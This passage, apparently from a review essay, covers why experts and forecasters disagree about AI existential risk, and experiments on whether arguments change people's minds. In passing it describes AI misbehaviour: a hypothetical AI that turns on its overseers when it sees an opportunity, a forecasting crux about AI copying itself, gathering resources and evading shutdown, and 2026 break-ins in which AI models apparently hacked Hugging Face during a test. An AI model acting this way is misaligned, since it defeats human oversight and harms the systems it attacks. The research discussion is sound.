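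Shah put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra work by people especially concerned about the long-term future. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that problems would show up early, and he thought researchers would fix them because nobody wants an AI that works against them. If progress came in a sudden jump instead, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though with far less confidence. Together, these figures imply that he gave a sudden jump a chance of at most about one in seven. Someone who otherwise agreed with him but gave a jump even odds would put the risk at 35% or more.

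The economist Robin Hanson was the only one of the four who argued for doing little now. He thought AGI was probably centuries away, because progress in most fields comes in small steps and earlier AI booms had produced little. He was content for about a hundred people to study the risk, but expected most work to be wasted until there was a concrete design to work on. He also worried that thousands of enthusiasts were raising false alarms, which would lead people to ignore a later, better-founded warning. This is a well-formed version of the option-value argument, because Hanson says what he expects to learn and why it is worth waiting for, but it depends heavily on his timescale.

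Adam Gleave, the fourth interviewee, thought there was about a 10% chance that safety was as hard as the most pessimistic researchers believed. He expected the field to turn to safety problems once they were less remote. He still favoured working on them, because some organisations were trying very hard to build AGI and he didn't think the field was doing the careful engineering needed to make it reliable.

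Unlike most of Gates's interviewees, these four said what would change their minds. Gleave would worry more if companies or countries began to race, or if someone found solid evidence for dangers that were then speculative. Christiano mentioned an AI that behaves well until it sees an opportunity, then turns on its overseers but fails to do lasting damage. The break-ins of July 2026 are not a clear case of this, because acting recklessly during a test is different from waiting for an opportunity. Shah disagreed with the pessimists most about whether progress would be gradual, but he thought they probably also differed over what researchers would do after such a warning. He expected researchers to solve the underlying problem, whereas a pessimist would expect a patch that works until the next, more capable system.

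## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates between opponents

Gates spent about an hour with each researcher and did most of the arguing. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave people who disagreed about existential risks more than four months to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments. The next year it had a smaller group debate only AI risk for eight weeks. Neither attempt brought the two sides much closer.

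### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which people made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams. The institute could reward accuracy on questions about the near future, but it could not wait until 2100 to award prizes. For later dates it used *reciprocal scoring*, which gave the best scores to forecasters who most closely predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. It also gave prizes for good written rationales, to encourage arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

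The table shows the final medians. A catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain. The expert figures come from about 30 AI specialists.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
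| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports that experts and superforecasters converged very little during the tournament. After months of discussion, the experts' median probability estimate for extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, though that was just five people. A high score shows that someone knows what the other forecasters think, which may have little to do with how well they judge AI risk. The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and talk to each other a lot, but the two groups were about equally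 good at predicting the experts.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or something equally transformative, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under this assumption, the experts' figure was six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

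The two groups agreed much more about what to do. The institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce various existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear weapons, only in the survey after the tournament, when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks. Hadshar suggests they thought work on AI risk was underfunded at its current level. They evidently thought a risk could justify action even if it was below 1% or highly uncertain.

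### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Some readers and participants thought the tournament gave people too little chance to persuade each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI, and that even a smart person could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant said they had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another said that team discussion tailed off.

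The institute's next study tested these explanations in April and May 2023 through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for their opposing views, as they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had argued well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to say more than 10%. Recruitment of the concerned group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because the organisers selected for opposing views, the gap between the groups is not evidence of how common either view is.

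The sceptics read a recommended series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

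The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
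| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards their opponents. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six credited the news that, after GPT-4's release, politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously than these participants had expected. A fourth had found evidence that modern humans were less to blame for the extinction of other human species than this participant had thought. The fifth, partly because of the discussions, gave more weight to AI taking over without killing everyone, which is not much more optimistic. The sixth gave no reason.

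One sceptic changed their forecast after thinking about forecasting rather than about AI. The sceptic began at one in 100 million, then said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that number, almost certainly upwards. Anyone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied the number by ten.

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, concerned participants wrote that extinction would need many unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everybody is very hard, and that the case for risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics had made the same points. For the concerned side, the sceptics wrote that alignment is a hard technical problem, that progress has been faster than people predicted, and that AI developers have incentives to be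 careless.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. They themselves judged how well the lists matched, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, so a subtler misunderstanding is possible. Still, a sceptic who can already explain the case for risk is unlikely to be persuaded by another summary of it.

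### How the study scored a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them about whether a particular event would happen by 2030. For the most promising cruxes, each person estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's estimates implied if the event did not happen.

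A good crux for one person is likely enough to matter and would change that person's mind a lot. Let C be the crux and U the catastrophe. The *value of information* is the expected size of the change in belief:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here P(U|C) is the probability of catastrophe if the crux happens. D measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

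D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

In their example, Alice puts the catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, D is about 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall, so the weighted average is about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217. The crux therefore scores about 2% of what certainty would, which put it among the better cruxes for the concerned group.

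A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is the amount by which a crux is expected to narrow the gap between two people. Blake, a sceptic, puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who is concerned, puts it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). The crux is whether an organisation that tests AI models will find by the end of 2030 that they can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. If so, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If not, they would move to 0.196% and 19.4%, narrowing it to about 19.

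The method weights the two outcomes by the pair's average probability for the finding. Blake's estimate is 15% and Yael's is 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 22%, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points. The study reports 21.48 because it measures disagreement on the logarithmic scale, finds an expected reduction of 5.35%, and applies that percentage to the original gap.

Yael can't expect to move towards Blake, because a rational forecast already accounts for the evidence the forecaster expects to see. Using Yael's own 31.5% probability of the finding, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. The one-point reduction comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's lower estimate of that probability. If they had agreed on it, they would have had no reason to expect the gap in percentage points to narrow.

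### What would change their minds

This was the study's best crux for narrowing disagreement, and it was the strongest one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. The 5% reduction is the median across all the pairs. For a few pairs the reduction would be much larger, including one at about 23%.

The table compares it with some of the others. Each figure is a median, often from a different person, so the figures in a row need not be consistent with each other.

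| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if yes / no: concerned | Risk if yes / no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
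| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if testers found those abilities, but they thought this very unlikely. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where years pass without such a finding and the concerned group becomes a little less worried. Some concerned participants thought that even a positive finding might be reassuring, because it would mean that the tests worked.

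For each side, the most informative crux by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The alignment researchers in the third row included Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. If they became less worried, the concerned group would be greatly reassured, but the median sceptic wouldn't react at all. One sceptic explained that these researchers already think so differently that a change in their views would not necessarily be a reason to follow them. The answer to that question would probably leave the two sides further apart.

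Questions about economic growth, compulsory testing of AI models and a partisan split over AI had no value as cruxes for the median participant on either side, although people often argue about these topics. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. For instance, many participants considered growth of 4% a year unremarkable.

No single event explained much. The study can't show how much several would explain together, because people were not asked what they would think if two or three happened at once. We also can't add up the percentages, since many of the events would tend to occur together.

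The conditional forecasts were also fragile. One question concerned two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's initial forecast. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because governments and the public were paying more attention. With eleven people on each side, many of the rankings could have differed by chance.

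### Agreement over a thousand years

The sides were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
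| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The two sides also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Their median estimates of the probability were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group.

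But they disagreed by four centuries about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected that important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that new systems would take a long time to come into wide use. They also gave about a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

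A thousand-year forecast is close to guesswork, and groups with similar totals can fear different outcomes. The sceptics gave relatively more weight to people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state, while the concerned group gave relatively more weight to AI killing everyone. If most of the danger lies after 2100, there is more time to learn, and the option-value argument for delaying expensive measures is stronger.

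Even so, the sceptics did not argue for inaction. Their estimate of 7.6% for this century would justify many precautions, although it includes outcomes less terrible than extinction. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. For people who think this way, the difference between 1% and 25% has little bearing on whether to act, though it may affect how much they would give up.

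### What has been scored since

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

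| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depend on how fast the same kind of AI improved, so they are closer to one test repeated than to four independent tests. A single row favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. Multiplying the ratios between the columns for all four rows gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that figure would hold only if the tests were independent.

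Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The superforecasters seem to have expected slower change than the experts did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

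Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk, so nobody can use this record to dismiss either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate. The AI results are a reason to distrust superforecasters' timelines for AI, but a weaker reason to distrust their extinction estimates, which also depend on whether advanced AI would be hostile and whether people could stop it.

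Most of the cruxes from the 2023 study resolve in 2030, but some of them would barely change either side's estimate of the risk. One asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved Hilbert problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would go from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's median was slightly lower if it happened than if it didn't.

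The July 2026 break-ins bear on a better question, which is whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. Sceptics cared fairly strongly about the answer. The break-ins arguably count as power-seeking, because the study's list of such behaviour includes hacking that the AI undertakes autonomously. The answer would be "yes" only if developers also tried to disable or destroy the system.

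Experts and superforecasters do respond to events. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose question about rapid progress caused the dispute over wording, has since reported that both groups updated their AI timelines. But people can change their timelines without changing their estimates of risk, as the AI Impacts surveys showed. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI this century, so they would probably move much closer to the concerned group only if they came to expect AI to become both dominant and dangerous much sooner.

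### Why the debate stalled

Of the possible explanations for the continued disagreement, the 2023 study tested lack of time most directly, and the results count against it. Sceptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject, with good access to people who could argue the other side, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. Years of contact might do more, but the study gives little reason to expect that a slightly longer debate would have produced agreement.

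Different starting assumptions explain the size of the gap better. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would keep surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

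This also affects who bears the burden of proof. A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. If five things must all go wrong, and each has a 25% chance of doing so, the risk is about 0.1%. If five things must all go right, and each has a 95% chance of doing so, the risk is about 23%. Two people could therefore reach roughly the medians of the two groups without either making an arithmetical mistake.

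Both calculations assume that the items are independent, which is doubtful. An AI that can deceive its developers is probably also better at evading regulators, so the sceptic's figure may be too low. A society careful enough to get one safeguard right will probably do better on the others, so the concerned person's figure may be too high. Both sides could work through the same list, estimating each step given the ones before it. This would show more clearly where they disagree than comparing the final numbers would.

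The lack of new evidence best explains why so few people changed their minds. Participants mostly exchanged arguments the other side could already state, and half of the concerned people who lowered their forecasts did so because of events outside the study. Adversarial collaborations between scientists usually involve running a study together, which produces new data. Even so, in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

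*Improving judgments of existential risk*, which proposes new kinds of forecasting tournament, argues that long-term debates stall because there are no reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims. The cruxes support this explanation. The median sceptic would still put the risk at only 1% if testers found that AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown, while the median concerned participant would still put it at almost 23% if testers had found nothing of the kind by the end of 2030.

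## Experiments on whether arguments change minds

The sceptics in the 2023 debate already knew the case for AI risk, but many AI researchers and members of the public know it much less well. To test whether it persuades them, an experimenter can give it to a randomly chosen group, give a *control group* an irrelevant text or nothing, and compare the two groups' answers.

### Severin Field's survey of AI experts

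Severin Field ran such an experiment for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Field used a language model to extract objections to AI safety from 42 of the Gates interviews, then turned the main ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before reading anything.

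| Statement | Share who agreed | Mean: safety researchers | Mean: academics | Mean: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
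| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

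The averages for safety researchers are all whole numbers of sevenths, so they probably come from just seven people.

At least 19% of respondents must have agreed with both the first and last statements, since 42% and 77% add up to 119%, even though the two statements sound like opposites. These respondents may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus. Or they may have thought somebody in the field should worry about AGI, though not necessarily them.

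Field found that some beliefs tend to go together. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that others overstate the risks. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and think researchers should be concerned. Field calls these two distinct worldviews, which seems too strong because the paper counts two beliefs as linked if their correlation is at least 0.25. At that level, many people will hold a mixture of both.

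### Why people who know the terms worry more

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. At least 37% had heard of this term, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 21%. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it.

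People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was weakly and negatively correlated (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

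Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But people who are already worried may be more likely to learn its vocabulary.

Safety researchers also account for part of the pattern, since they know the terms and chose a career that fits their worry. Suppose 26 respondents knew "scalable oversight" well and four of them (15%) thought we can always turn AI off. If eight of the 26 were safety researchers who all disagreed, the figure for the other 18 would be 22%. That is still well below 41%, but the gap would shrink by more than a quarter.

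Respondents can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them barely knew the term.

### Five minutes of reading

A better test of whether ignorance causes scepticism is to give people the missing information and see what happens. After the first round of ratings, Field's survey randomly assigned each person one of four short passages:

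- Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which summarises the worry about alignment
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mostly about other technologies
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a neutral WIRED article on preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction

People then rated the nine statements again. They had become slightly more concerned, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Aschenbrenner's scenario got much the same response as the WIRED article. Readers found Russell the most convincing. One respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph.

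Field thinks the small shifts support the idea of two worldviews that resist change. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, and groups that small could fail to reveal a useful effect. The passages were also poorly suited to correcting ignorance, since only Russell's mainly explained alignment and each took less than five minutes to read. The experiment is still evidence against the hope that a short article will change many sceptical researchers' minds, because an effect that large would probably have shown up.

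A longer event at Harvard in March 2026 seemed to have a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after Soares gave a talk on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered questions from Kestin and the public. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the mean probability given for extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

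The newcomers moved most, which seems to support Field's suggestion, but they had not been less worried than the others to begin with. Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between familiarity and estimated risk before the talk. The event also had no control group, and people who go to a talk with that title are hardly typical. Some may have raised their answer because the speaker plainly wanted them to, which researchers call a *demand effect*.

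### A control argument about music

The AI Impacts poll *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows how useful a control can be. In four rounds in 2024, about 570 Americans gave their probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one text, and gave the probability again. Ten of the texts were arguments for AI risk. The eleventh, the control, was also introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

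In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points, which is very little given a starting average of 24% and a starting median of 11%.

| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Raised them most | People's own goals are bad for humanity; AI gives people catastrophic tools; AI makes events too fast to control |
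| Raised them less | AI is like a second, smarter species; capable AI agents have the wrong goals; humans become inferior to AI |
| Did roughly worst | AI systems are powerful black boxes; AI will have large impacts; many AI systems interact badly; AI will help make music |
| Did worst of all | Experts think there is a substantial risk |

The text about music came third from the bottom, ahead of two of the real arguments. It also came third from the top when people rated how compelling they found what they had read. They may have meant only that AI probably will make a lot of music, which is hard to dispute. Either way, a high rating for "compelling" is almost no evidence that an argument has raised anyone's estimate of the risk.

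It is not very surprising that expert opinion failed to raise people's estimates of the risk, because the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, as a reader of the AI Impacts post noticed. Someone who starts at 20% and gives the experts' figure equal weight should come down to 12.5%. People who saw the text may therefore have trusted the experts and updated sensibly. That is a failure for a campaigner who wants higher estimates, but not necessarily for someone who wants accurate ones.

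In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments listed underneath. Of 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, the average shift became positive. Other things may also have changed between rounds, but the size of the difference suggests that a one-sided text may lose much of its effect once readers see counterarguments. At Harvard, Kestin also raised counterarguments and the estimates still went up, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

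The answer format also affected the results. People using a slider moved more in both directions than those who typed a number or pressed a button for a range, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. Some of the people who appeared to change their minds had therefore probably meant to give the same answer again. People using buttons gave lower starting estimates. Two of the buttons were for "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made small answers seem more acceptable.

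### Asking people whether they have changed their minds

A pilot study by Noah Wilson got much stronger results from texts that took about three minutes to read. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four explanations of AI risk and then asked how it had affected them. Of the participants, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about as many said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

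That is almost four times the share who raised their estimates in the AI Impacts poll. The texts may have been better, but the main reason is probably how Wilson asked the question. He had people report their own change instead of measuring their opinion twice, and he had no control group, so a demand effect could account for much of the result. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and family.

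Wilson reports an effect size of 0.228 and interprets it as a moderate impact on concern, but the figure measures how much the results of the four texts differed from each other, not how much reading any of them changed people's concern. The differences were not statistically significant, so the most successful text, a story about gradually losing control to AI, may have done best by chance.

### The texts researchers liked best

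For researchers, the best-known comparison of reading materials is a pilot study by Gates and Burns (2022), *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. They gave about 28 randomly selected authors from three machine learning conferences the same eight texts and talks. The authors rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. In order of preference, the results were:

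1. Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI*
2. Vael Gates, a talk on the interviews with researchers
3. Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety
4. John Schulman, on frequent arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano, on current work in alignment
7. Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard
8. Joe Carlsmith, on existential risk from power-seeking AI

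The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. In their comments, they said they disliked philosophical approaches and anything that seemed speculative or emphasised fear, and they asked for empirical evidence. People already worried about AI favour Cotra, Christiano and Carlsmith, so they may be recommending the wrong material to colleagues.

The exact ranking of the texts means little. When participants rated how much they liked each text, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 out of 7 and Gates 5.4, a gap that chance could easily produce. Everyone read the texts in a set order and knew who had written them. Carlsmith's text might have scored higher under a famous machine learning researcher's name. Gates's ratings may also have been skewed because participants were waiting for Gates to pay them, although they seemed quite willing to criticise.

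A bigger problem is that nobody asked whether the texts had changed the participants' view of the risk, so an article that wasn't about AI risk could have won. Readers who commented on Gates and Burns pointed out that the winner, Steinhardt's series, makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment.

The easiest way to get a high agreement rating is generally to tell readers what they already think, so a high rating doesn't show that a text changed their minds. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 1%. She reads an essay arguing that larger models will behave in surprising ways, which she already believed, and gives it 7 for agreement, but her estimate stays at 1%. Then she reads Carlsmith, finds half of his premises doubtful and gives him 3, but one of them bothers her and she raises her estimate to 2%.

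A popular text could still be the better choice. One commenter suggested that it might get researchers thinking about related topics and make them more receptive months later. The ratings can't show whether this happens, but it is plausible, and a follow-up after several months could test it.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction will draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments took place in the United States, except for half of the second, which was in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and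 a control group read no headlines.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. People were rating what AI could do, so someone could give a high rating and still believe that AI won't cause such harm.

The results for immediate harms were less consistent. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests.

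| Effect of extinction headlines on views of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| The same | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

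Only the change of −0.42 suggests distraction. Its p-value was just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment, which had more participants, found a small change in the opposite direction. Overall, the evidence is against a substantial distraction effect on what people believe. People in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

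The critics could reply that their claim was about attention, which is limited. Readers can give high ratings to both bias and extinction, but newspapers have limited space and governments have limited budgets. To test the claim, a study would have to make people choose between the risks or track what newspapers and governments do. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of coverage.

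### Messages that make people act

Campaigners often care more about whether people will sign a petition or write to a politician than about what they believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

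Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their method can't establish that, because one message has to rank last even if they all work. The study had no participants who read only about extinction or who read no message at all, so it can't measure how many people any one message would move. The ranking does give campaigners who have room for a single message a reason to prefer one about jobs or children.

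A British trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026 is better evidence because it randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who wants campaigners to change their approach, reports the results. On an index of mobilisation, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

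Extinction therefore came last in two large samples, on different sides of the Atlantic and with different methods. According to its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab aimed to produce evidence that campaigners could use immediately, and the trial serves that purpose well. It is less relevant to whether people find the argument about extinction risk convincing. A person could accept a 10% risk of extinction and still not sign a petition about it because the problem seems too big for one, though she might sign at once to stop a data centre from raising her electricity bill.

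Campaigners may not have to choose between current problems and future catastrophes. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions to messages as they heard them. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, and only then raising future catastrophes. Engagious found that this worked with all four groups. But it didn't randomly assign some people to hear the same points in a different order, so the order may not have mattered.

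### Conversations with chatbots

A chatbot can respond to each person's own doubts, while a leaflet gives everyone the same argument. The closest large experiments are about subjects other than AI risk. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked to people about a conspiracy theory they believed and answered their reasons with evidence, which reduced their belief. The experimenters then changed one feature at a time to find out why. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation to some as an explicit debate, and gave some a single tailored message instead of a dialogue.

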